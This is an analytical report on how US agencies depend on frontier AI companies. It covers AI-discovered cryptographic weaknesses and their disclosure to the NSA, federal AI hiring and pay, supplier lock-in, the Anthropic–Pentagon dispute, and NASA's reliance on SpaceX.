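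Britain's GCHQ had a similar lead in public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Clifford Cocks, a GCHQ mathematician, found a practical method in 1973. Three researchers at MIT published essentially the same method, RSA, in 1978, and it later protected much of the commercial internet. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997.

The agencies' lead had probably shrunk by the time AI arrived. NIST, which sets the standards for civilian cryptography, chose today's main cipher, AES, through an open competition that two Belgian cryptographers won. It also used a public process to develop the post-quantum standards it released in 2024. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, but the mathematics behind the new standards should resist such an attack.

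### The findings Anthropic published

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. The first was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. NIST was considering HAWK for a future standard, but nobody had deployed it.

The attack roughly halves HAWK's security, measured in bits. Each bit doubles the work of breaking a code, so a scheme that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only about 2⁶⁴. Doubling the size of the keys could restore the lost security, but it would make HAWK slower, and efficiency was the main reason to want it. Anthropic's code took a few hours to break a weakened version that HAWK's designers had offered as a challenge. Other people can easily check this result by running the code.

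The second attack was much less important. It works only on a version of AES cut down to seven rounds of scrambling, while the full version uses 10, 12 or 14, depending on the length of the key. It modestly improves on a 2013 result. An attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

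The HAWK attack combined tools that cryptographers already had. Specialists could have found it, but there are few of them and they had not tried hard enough. An agency with hundreds of mathematicians could have made the necessary effort in secret.

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind NIST's post-quantum standards. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, jokes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic was nevertheless "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, found the result reassuring because the companies were evidently looking for weaknesses in the new standards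 and this was the best they had found.

### The findings the companies withheld

The public first heard of the more serious discoveries from the government. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography in use. It told the operators of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. But in a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

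These messages are compatible because replacing encryption takes years, and spies can store encrypted communications now and decrypt them later. A diplomatic cable intercepted in 2026 may still be sensitive in 2050, though someone's shopping history probably won't be.

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He declined to name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

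Two days later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026). Each said it had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", so no software patch can remove them, and users have to switch to a different encryption method. NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government but did not disclose how or when they found them.

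| Announced in 2026 | Finding | Threat to systems in use | Details published |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Attack on HAWK | None | Yes |
| July | Attack on a shortened AES | None | Yes |
| November | Quantum attack on post-quantum mathematics | Only theoretical | Yes |
| December | Weaknesses in some current cryptography | Not immediate, but serious enough to speed up replacement | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. That is well before the federal government's 2030 deadline, which an order earlier in the year had brought forward from 2035. The companies know what the attacks can do, so their haste is better evidence of the danger than their reassurances. But they are well placed to change quickly and have an obvious interest in looking responsible.

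### Which codes are affected

Outsiders have tried to infer from the NSA's advice which algorithms are weak, and several suspect elliptic-curve cryptography, a more efficient alternative to RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda concludes that elliptic curves using 256-bit numbers are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include P-256, one of the most common curves on the internet. The NSA still accepts a larger curve, P-384, and RSA with long keys as temporary alternatives. Valsorda also thinks the attack works on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no big advance in quantum computers.

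Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so the December advice would probably have included them even if nobody had found a new attack. According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier later heard from a trusted source that P-256 was broken, though cryptographers may call a code broken even when an attack is impractical. Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

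This uncertainty makes it harder to decide what to replace. Suppose a hospital has one system that uses P-256 and another that uses RSA, and can afford to replace only one this year. If Valsorda is right, it should start with P-256, but officials have not published enough for the hospital to know whether he is. NIST, the agency it would normally look to for guidance, issued a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. Soghoian points out that NIST did not seem to address the private disclosures.

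### Whom the companies told

The companies told the US government about the findings before they told the public. No published rule appears to have required this, though the framework for testing unreleased models is secret and might include a duty to report such discoveries. Anthropic could have published its findings, as it had with its attack on HAWK, briefed academic cryptographers, or protected its own systems and told no one. It helped the government even though the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, still excluded it as a supply-chain risk.

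Publishing the findings immediately would have been reckless if attackers could have used them before most organisations could replace their encryption. Security researchers often give the maker of a faulty product time to fix it before they publish. There is no single maker to tell about a mathematical weakness in a common standard, so it was sensible to tell the government first.

Reporting weaknesses to the NSA is awkward, however, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. If it learns of a weakness early, it can warn American agencies, but it can also read other people's messages until they change their encryption. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it secret for spying, but Soghoian does not consider the procedure balanced. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has used any of these findings.

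Once the government knew, the companies no longer decided alone what to publish. Their statement described "close consultation on what to disclose and when". Reuters reported that Anthropic had paused its cryptography research in October and Google in November, and that OpenAI had also paused such work. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report and attributes the pauses to an NSA request. The agency disputed such reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

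Reuters also described rules that the NSA had proposed to the companies. People doing sensitive code-breaking work at AI companies would need security clearances, and commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses with AI. The companies, which now choose whom to tell about significant findings, would have to show them to the NSA first. The NSA would still depend on the companies to run the searches and recognise an important result.

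Industry leaders and independent experts object that such controls would harm national security, Geller reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar case for continuing the research. Cryptographers trust a code because it has survived repeated attempts to break it. Stopping American companies from trying would not stop anyone abroad. The NSA can reasonably reply that secrecy gives organisations more time to change their encryption, even if a foreign developer eventually finds the same weaknesses. How much time depends mostly on how far behind the foreign models are, which neither side can know exactly.

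### Whether the agencies already knew

The companies' discoveries are strong evidence that their models can do cryptography at a very high level. If the affected codes are the ones based on elliptic curves, AI found something that about 40 years of public academic research had missed. But the NSA and GCHQ may have known about the weaknesses for years without publishing them.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, argues that the NSA already knew of the attack in 2015. That year it removed P-256 from its approved list but kept the larger P-384, and restored RSA at a lower security level than it required of elliptic curves. It also advised suppliers still using RSA not to spend much on moving to elliptic curves. Wang adds that if the attack had surprised the NSA in 2026, the agency would have been more worried that someone might soon extend it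 to P-384.

Each of these facts has another plausible explanation. The 2015 list also dropped the smallest version of AES, which few cryptographers consider weak, so the NSA may simply have been raising its requirements. The NSA said it brought back RSA because older systems would remain in use for longer than it had planned. It told suppliers to wait because quantum computers would eventually threaten elliptic curves anyway. It may have kept P-384 because it had studied the companies' attacks closely enough to see that they do not extend to larger curves.

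Whitehouse's description of the discovery as "new" is some evidence against Wang's theory, but he may have meant only that it was new to the public. His centre belongs to GCHQ, which would not say so if it had been using the weakness for a decade. The NSA's urgent advice is not much evidence either way. The agency had an obvious reason to warn people if the discovery surprised it, and a similar reason if it already knew, because two companies had found the weaknesses separately and other developers might soon find them too.

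If the NSA did not know, it depended on private companies to learn about a danger in its own field. If it did know, it needed only their cooperation in keeping the details secret, as it had needed IBM's in the 1970s. But IBM had to keep quiet about a single technique, while an AI company that keeps one weakness secret may have a model that can find others. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

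Historians may eventually learn who found the weaknesses first. GCHQ took 24 years to reveal Cocks's method, and a similar delay now would last until 2050.

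## Hiring and keeping AI experts in government

The NSA employs enough mathematicians to check what AI companies tell it about encryption. Most science agencies have far fewer people who could check a company's claims about a frontier model. The government lost thousands of technical staff in 2025, and its main attempt to recruit new ones is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), its human resources agency, launched that December.

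### The US Tech Force

The Tech Force programme aims to hire about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for two years each. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) assesses applicants and puts those who qualify on a shared list that any agency can hire from, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in December that the first 1,000 might be in place by the end of March, but only 10 had started work by late May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

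| Stage | Date (2026) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Had expressed interest | By March | 35,000 |
| Had applied | By March | Just under 10,000 |
| On lists sent to agencies | Mid-April | More than 700 |
| Hired | Late May | About 200 |
| Started work | Late May | 10 |
| Started work | June | About 60 |
| Started work | 17 November | About 500 |

The application figures come from Federal News Network (2026), and the November count comes from *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (Alder, 2026). The programme had enough applicants, and much of the delay came after OPM had chosen its candidates.

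Kupor blamed a "heavyweight process". Agencies' personnel offices weren't used to hiring from a central list, and some were unsure whether they had to give priority to laid-off federal employees, which wasn't required. The housing department was only starting background checks on the people it had chosen in late May. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that bringing in a new employee takes a long time even when Tech Force supplies the candidate. Pete Waterman, who runs the FedRAMP security programme, wrote on LinkedIn that the preference for military veterans in federal hiring had made things difficult. He was put on administrative leave for a time because of the post.

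Money may be another obstacle. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, suggests that Congress fund the posts directly and that the Office of Personnel Management match recruits to agencies, so that agencies don't compete for the same few people.

Hiring has sped up since the summer. Between June and mid-November the programme added almost 90 people a month, and at that pace it will reach 1,000 in about May 2027, more than a year late.

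Few of the recruits are likely to be experts on frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025) described the plan as hiring 1,000 AI experts, but Nextgov/FCW describes the recruits as early-career software and data engineers, with cybersecurity added in April. They can connect a model to an agency's databases, but a recent graduate has probably never trained a large model. The published totals don't show how many recruits went to science agencies. NASA has had its own branch of the programme, NASA Force, since March, and Kupor plans similar ones for other departments.

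The recruits replace only a small part of what the government lost. More than 16,500 IT workers have left since President Trump took office, according to OPM data in FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). That is 33 departures for every recruit at work in November. The administration also closed 18F, a GSA team of software specialists that helped other agencies.

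### A reserve of outside experts

In June 2026 Trump ordered the creation of an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts who work outside government and help when needed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave OPM 120 days, until early October, to "initiate efforts" to establish it, a deadline OPM could meet without recruiting anyone.

LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) recommends a reserve corps of AI experts who already have security clearances, along with "zero-hour" contracts, which cost little until the government calls on the expert. If a hostile group used a frontier model to speed up cyberattacks, the government would need specialists within days, faster than it can hire permanent staff.

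The national commission on AI that Congress set up proposed a civilian digital reserve corps several years ago, according to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*, but Congress did not create one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, warns in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that the new reserve has no funding of its own and no law establishing it, so the next administration could drop it. The group wants Congress to write the reserve into law.

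President Biden launched the National AI Talent Surge in October 2023 through an executive order on AI, and a task force coordinated hiring across agencies (AI and Tech Talent Task Force, *AI Talent Surge Progress Report*, 2024). Thousands of AI professionals had applied by the following June (Mulligan, *Growing the Commitment to Public Service in the Technology Ecosystem*, 2024), and the government had hired a little over 200 by that summer. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The job cuts that followed fell early on probationary employees, who are easier to dismiss. Anyone hired through the surge in the previous year was probably still on probation.

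### The pay gap

Tech Force recruits earn $150,000 to $200,000 because the Office of Personnel Management places them at grade 14 of 15 on the main federal pay scale. An older fellowship, the US Digital Corps, starts people in Washington at $86,000. One person familiar with Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lack the usual experience for grade 14, and wondered how their new colleagues would react.

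The high starting pay leaves little room for raises. Grade 15 pay stops at $197,200, according to the NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), and OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) allows up to $228,000 for senior scientific posts. A recruit at the top of the Tech Force range could therefore gain at most $28,000 a year by moving into one of those posts.

| Position | Annual pay |
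|---|---|
| Digital Corps fellow, starting | $86,000 |
| Tech Force recruit | $150,000–200,000 |
| Federal grade 15, maximum | $197,200 |
| Senior federal scientific post, maximum | $228,000 |
| OpenAI employee, average stock award in 2025 | $1.5 million |

OpenAI's average stock compensation figure comes from Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, and excludes cash salary. Across roughly 4,000 employees, it totals $6 billion, more than the federal government spent on AI research in fiscal 2025. The average probably overstates what a typical employee gets, because a few star researchers receive very large awards, and the stock could lose value. But even a third of the average would be more than twice the highest federal science salary.

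Low pay also makes it hard to hire short-term consultants. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) lists rates of up to about $630 a day, while the average OpenAI stock award works out to about $5,800 per working day.

The contractor-run laboratories can pay above the federal ceilings, though comparable pay averages for their AI staff are hard to find. But they have no stock to offer, and their salaries still come mostly from public money. The $30 million award for the Argonne-led models consortium would cover one year of average OpenAI stock awards for 20 people.

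### Reasons other than pay

AI companies have far more computing power than government laboratories for testing whether a training method works at full scale. Researchers also learn the companies' unpublished methods mainly by working there. Those who leave for government stop learning the new methods, and confidentiality agreements may restrict how they use what they already know.

Agencies probably lose some of their best candidates to slow hiring, since candidates can take another job while they wait. People hired for classified work must also wait for a security clearance, which is why both LawAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation want reservists to get theirs in advance.

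Federal jobs also used to be unusually secure, which partly made up for lower pay. The government shed more than 300,000 of them in 2025, so job security is now a much weaker reason to take one. Lockwood cites budget swings of 8% as a sign that the government lacks long-term commitment. He doesn't think work-life balance will attract people either. He argues that highly motivated people overwork wherever they are, and that many big technology companies also offer work-life balance.

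### Movement in both directions

The evidence on who moves between government and AI companies is mostly anecdotal. OPM's figure of 16,500 departures covers all IT staff, including people who ran email servers, and does not show where they went.

Senior people have moved in both directions between government and technology companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of NIST's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives, including OpenAI's Kevin Weil, part-time officers in its reserve. These few cases don't show whether the government is gaining or losing expertise overall.

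Company staff also work with agencies without permanently leaving their employers. OpenAI researchers with security clearances advise the nuclear weapons laboratories. Tech Force is borrowing managers from its roughly 40 partner companies, which include Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. These managers take unpaid leave but keep company stock they have earned but not yet received. The Justice Department approved the arrangement in March 2026. In late May, FedScoop reported that more than 15 managers were waiting for a suitable agency and that the first would start the following week.

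Ethics experts worry about the stock. If a manager with $1 million in Nvidia stock helped an agency choose between Nvidia and AMD chips, and the choice raised Nvidia's share price by 1%, the manager would gain $10,000. Federal law generally bars officials from working on decisions that affect their own finances, so the manager would probably have to stay out of the decision. The agency would then lose its borrowed expert for the purchase where it most needed advice.

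### What an informed buyer can judge

An informed buyer knows enough about a technology to judge what it is paying for. Oak Ridge was an informed buyer when it wrote the requirements for Summit. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the Pentagon needs the same kind of expertise in AI to assess commercial models independently and keep control of the systems it relies on.

Suppose an agency wants a company to retrain a model on decades of the agency's archived experiments. The specification has to state which tasks the model should improve at and how much general ability it may lose. An official who has never seen retraining damage a model may leave out the second part and get a model that is better at chemistry but worse at writing code. If one company bids $5 million and another $20 million, someone has to judge whether the cheaper plan includes enough computing and testing to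 work.

Checking a supplier's claims takes similar knowledge. A buyer who trusted the advertised speed of Argonne's Solstice would expect it to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a day and a half, when it would take about 13 days.

An agency can judge many AI purchases without staff who have trained a model. To choose a chatbot, for example, its scientists can write 200 questions from their own work, keep them private and mark the answers. If a model gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish it from a model that gets 95%. CAISI writes useful tests although it has never built a frontier model. Agencies need experienced model trainers mostly for custom training, large computing deals and deciding whether a company's explanation of a failure is plausible.

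Even simple tests take staff time, though, and the cuts have made that scarce. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called it "untenable" to keep a person checking the AI's work (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency that can't do its own checking has to rely on the supplier's figures and may ask the supplier what to buy next, so it learns little about the alternatives. Meanwhile, the supplier learns more about the agency with each contract. HHS's plan to buy Claude without competition may be an example.

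A House draft of the annual defence bill would require people in critical purchasing jobs at the Pentagon to demonstrate their skills, including AI literacy, and a training certificate alone would not count as proof. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the Pentagon would define "AI literacy" itself, so the rule could be strict or nearly meaningless.

### What has worked so far

Lockwood suggests sabbaticals and joint appointments, in which a scientist works for both a laboratory and a company. A person who spends half the week at a company keeps up with its methods and may earn far more than a laboratory could pay. The arrangement creates the same conflict of interest as the borrowed managers' stock, and there is little evidence yet of how well it works for frontier AI.

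Fellowships have a longer record. The US Digital Corps graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). But as of May it had not taken in a new class since Trump returned to office, so the graduates must have joined under Biden. The programme was meant to lead into permanent government jobs, so the number of fellows who stayed in government is a better measure of its success than the size of the class.

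The government has tried contractor-run institutes the longest, in the form of the national laboratories. Their freedom to set pay has helped them keep world-class experts in simulation, but they have not produced a leading AI model. Lockwood left a laboratory run by the University of California, so he was not on the federal pay scale. Britain's AI Security Institute is more encouraging, because it is part of the government and still has far more staff than CAISI. It tests models rather than training them, and testing takes far less computing.

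Lockwood's advice to plan for constant turnover has a precedent in laboratories, which already hire young researchers to prepare scientific programs for each new supercomputer, knowing that many will "graduate" to industry. Tech Force also does not necessarily expect recruits to stay. If it hired 1,000 people every year and all of them served two years, agencies would have 2,000 at a time, half of them with less than a year's experience. That arrangement is fine for a short software project but poorly suited to long contracts. A recruit who started in November 2026 will leave in November 2028, a month before the discount in OpenAI's government-wide agreement runs out.

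## Who depends on whom: the cases compared

An agency with good technical staff can recognise a bad offer from an AI company, but it can turn the offer down only if it has an alternative. Its bargaining power also depends on what the company wants from it and on which of them can cut the other off. The eight cases differ widely on these points. The replacement times in the table are rough estimates.

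| Case | Who holds the weights | Who pays | Time to replace the supplier | Who can stop the service | What the government gives in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | OpenAI, with a copy at Los Alamos | Not disclosed | Months, but the copy keeps working | Los Alamos; OpenAI can only withhold updates | Expertise on weapons, feedback from scientists |
| Genesis Mission | Mostly the companies | Agencies in money, companies mainly in credits | Hours for a model on the shared gateway, months or more for chips | Either side | Data, facilities, scientists' expertise |
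| Public models | Anyone, after release | The Energy Department and its partners | A year or so for the next model | Nobody, once the weights are public | Data, sites, expert testing |
| Government-wide chatbots | The companies | Agencies, at a discount | Days to months | Either side | Fees and millions of potential users |
| Removal of Claude | Anthropic, with copies on Pentagon systems | Agencies | About a week at some civilian agencies, up to six months at the Pentagon | The president, until a court intervened | Contracts, clearances, nuclear expertise |
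| Testing before release | The companies | The government pays the testers, companies lend the models | No substitute | Companies can withhold a model, the government can restrict its sale | Test results, perhaps a smoother release |
| Weaknesses in encryption | The companies | The companies | Unclear, since the NSA's own abilities are secret | The companies, perhaps under pressure from the NSA | Expert checking, a way to warn users |
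| Recruitment | Not applicable | Agencies | Months for each hire | The employee or the agency | Salary, experience of government |

### Where the cases agree and differ

Private companies trained every frontier model in these cases, and the government often gave them something other than money. NNSA's knowledge of nuclear weapons was probably worth more to Anthropic than any fee NNSA could have paid, because no other customer could have supplied that knowledge.

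The government also caused both of the major interruptions in 2026. Trump's order removed Claude from federal agencies, and the June export controls cut off nearly everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In none of the eight cases did an AI company choose to cut off a science agency. A laboratory director worried about losing a model therefore had more reason to fear the White House than the supplier. But the companies were competing for federal customers with prices close to zero, and they may behave differently once those customers find it harder to switch suppliers.

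The cases differ most in how easily an agency could replace its supplier, and this depends more on the task than on the agency. Treasury engineers could write code with another company's model within days. NNSA had no substitute for Claude in its nuclear tests. The Pentagon's military work fell in between. Segal notes that Claude was supporting US operations in Iran when the Pentagon designated its maker a supply-chain risk. This helps explain why the department gave itself six months to remove Claude.

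Foreign governments are in a weaker position than any US agency because either the company or Washington can cut off their access. After the June controls, some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### How much a supplier can charge

A simple example shows how an alternative supplier limits the price. The best AI model is worth 100 units of money a year to an agency, the next best is worth 80, and switching has a one-time cost of 30. For simplicity, the rival charges only enough to cover its costs, and "price" means the amount the current supplier charges above that level.

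The agency is left with 100 − *p* if it stays and pays a price *p*, or 80 − 30 = 50 in the first year if it switches. It will stay as long as 100 − *p* is at least 50, so the supplier can charge up to 50. Of that, 20 reflects a better product and 30 comes from lock-in.

The agency could instead keep the rival's model on standby, with security approval in place, software connected and tests up to date. If this costs 10 and cuts the switching cost to 5, switching would leave the agency with 75, so the supplier can charge no more than 25. Including the cost of the standby, the agency pays at most 35 instead of 50. The agency gets this benefit even if it never uses the standby, as long as the supplier knows it exists.

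The saving shrinks if the agency plans further ahead. Over *n* years, the highest yearly price is 20 plus the switching cost divided by *n*.

| Years the agency plans ahead | Highest yearly cost without a standby | Highest yearly cost with a standby, including 10 a year to maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 31.7 |

At three years, lower prices no longer cover the cost of the standby. It may still be worth having as insurance, since it would save an agency that suddenly lost its supplier 25 in switching costs and several weeks of confusion. If 20 agencies shared the gateway and each paid 2 for it, the standby would be worthwhile at all three horizons.

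The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Restraint.** Suppliers rarely charge the maximum. If this one could get only half of it, the standby would reduce the agency's first-year cost from 25 to 22.5, hardly worth the trouble.
- **Changing ranks.** The second-best model may be the best by next spring. Rivals also cut prices. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price reductions on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.
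- **Shortages.** If computing is scarce everywhere, all suppliers may raise their prices together, and a standby won't help.
- **Terms other than price.** A supplier can use its power to restrict uses or to keep rights over data. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over permitted uses, and price had little to do with it.
- **Tasks with no second-best model.** In a case like NNSA's tests, the supplier's limit is the full 100.

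It also assumes that an agency can pressure a company only by threatening to stop buying from it. That is true of most customers, but the government can also restrict the company's sales to everyone else.

### What the Pentagon's money was worth to Anthropic

A federal contract can be very small relative to an AI company's revenue. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so the full agreement equaled a little more than one day's revenue.

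That comparison slightly understates the Pentagon's importance to Anthropic, because the company was much smaller when the dispute began. Spread evenly over its term, the agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter.

| Quarter | What was happening | Anthropic's revenue | Largest possible share from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third of 2025 | The agreement began | $1.4 billion | 1.8% |
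| First of 2026 | The Pentagon designated Anthropic | About $4.8 billion | 0.5% |
| Second of 2026 | The Commerce Department imposed export controls | $11.6 billion | 0.2% |
| Third of 2026 | Both courts ruled | $17 billion | 0.15% |

Nolan gives three of the revenue figures, and the one for early 2026 follows from the 144% growth she reports for the next quarter.

Anthropic's total income from military work was probably larger than the agreement suggests, since it also sells through other companies. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone might be at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. But even $500 million would be 1.5% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

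Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that Anthropic "still relies heavily on federal contracts". The revenue figures make this hard to believe. Federal customers would have had to spend $1.7 billion on Claude in three months to provide even a tenth of third-quarter revenue. Stanford HAI counted $5.9 billion in federal awards for AI-related work, across all suppliers, for the whole of 2024.

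Contract money gives the state little leverage over a company as large as Anthropic. Hegseth could threaten to cancel the $200 million agreement, but Anthropic could replace the income in days. The same money would matter far more to a small developer like Arcee, since it would pay for ten models at the reported cost of Arcee's Trinity Large. Agencies may therefore find small suppliers more willing to accept their terms.

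### Powers that reach other customers

Export controls are much more powerful than a cancelled contract because they affect sales to the public. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If Fable and Mythos had brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, 18 days offline would have cost it about $230 million, more than the entire Pentagon agreement. The actual loss may have been smaller, since customers could switch to older models.

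The controls also changed the company's behaviour. Before they were imposed, Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Sobhan reported that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

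The Pentagon's March designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk could force government contractors to stop using Claude, O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. The law firm Taft, in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), advised contractors to look for Claude in their own and their suppliers' products, and to move federal work to other models before the six months ran out. Switching costs normally help a supplier keep its customers, but a contractor that kept using Claude risked losing its military business, which makes up most of the business of a company like Lockheed Martin. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) called the designation a very blunt tool, though arguably the Pentagon's best one for keeping Claude out of contractors' software.

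The harm from the designation is hard to measure. Rao feared a loss of billions and called the damage "almost impossible to reverse", yet revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. A court had blocked some of the measures by then, and sales might have grown faster without the dispute. Still, the company kept growing after the government used one of its harshest procurement powers against it, so other large AI companies may now fear the threat less.

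The Defense Production Act of 1950 would instead force a company to supply the government. It lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of others. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but did not. The government could probably use it to get priority access to an existing product. It is much less certain that the law could be used to make a company retrain a model to remove its refusals, and no law can make researchers do their best work on the next model.

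At the extreme, the government could seize an AI company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that the Constitution lets the government take almost any property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". He suggests that it might get Anthropic for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking from investors. But even half of that would be $700 billion, more than 160 times what the government spent on AI research in fiscal 2025. The president would also need legal authority, which the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman lacked when he seized the country's steel mills. The staff could also resign, taking with them much of the knowledge needed to build a successor.

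### What the government can offer or withhold

The government also has things the companies want, above all its scientific and medical data. But an agency can bargain with a dataset only once, because withdrawing access after a company has trained on it does not remove what the model has learned. The agency therefore has to get its terms in writing before training begins.

Land and electricity matter because AI companies are building on an enormous scale. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic alone had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, for private data centres and new power supplies. This gives the department some influence over companies that want to build there. But most data centres are on private land, where utilities and local governments have more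 say than the department.

Security clearances let the government control who does classified work. An AI company can't support that work without cleared staff, so it would lose its classified contracts if it lost its clearances, though these contracts are a small part of its income. The NSA's proposed rules for code-breaking would extend clearances to research that companies now do on their own. The rules would give the government more power over a company if they let officials decide who may do research that the company needs for its other products.

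The companies have legal and financial defences against all of this. Courts can block an unlawful order, as one did for Anthropic in March. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover its operating expenses for about two years with no revenue.

But its spending commitments are about six times as large as that reserve, so it needs rapid growth and patient investors, and it is sensitive to anything that worries them. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it might suffer "material revenue losses" from the government's actions (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) adds that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies list almost every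 conceivable danger in these documents, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages, so the warning is not a forecast. Bove argues more convincingly that the planned share sale gave Anthropic a reason to make peace in June.

### NASA and SpaceX

NASA has depended on a private company for longer than the AI agencies have, and its experience is a useful test of whether a second supplier helps.

Between the space shuttle's retirement in 2011 and SpaceX's first crewed flight in 2020, Russia's Soyuz was NASA's only way to get astronauts to the International Space Station. The price of a Soyuz seat rose from a little over $20 million in the mid-2000s to more than $80 million by the late 2010s. Inflation and higher costs account for some of the increase, but it is roughly what the bargaining model predicts for a buyer with no alternative.

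NASA had meanwhile hired two American companies in 2014, giving Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion for its Starliner capsule and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion for Dragon. SpaceX began regular crew flights in 2020. Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024, and on that flight its thrusters failed and its helium leaked. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts returned on a Dragon in March 2025.

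On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Elon Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon immediately. Four people on the space station were relying on a docked Dragon to get home. Musk withdrew the threat within hours.

It is unclear why Musk backed down. Earlier that week he had predicted that SpaceX would have revenue of about $15.5 billion in 2025, including $1.1 billion from NASA. NASA's share, about 7%, was much larger than the Pentagon agreement's share of Anthropic's revenue ever was, and SpaceX also had large military contracts. The government would also have struggled to carry out its own threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reviewed the contracts after the quarrel and concluded that it couldn't cancel most of them without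 harming NASA and the Pentagon.

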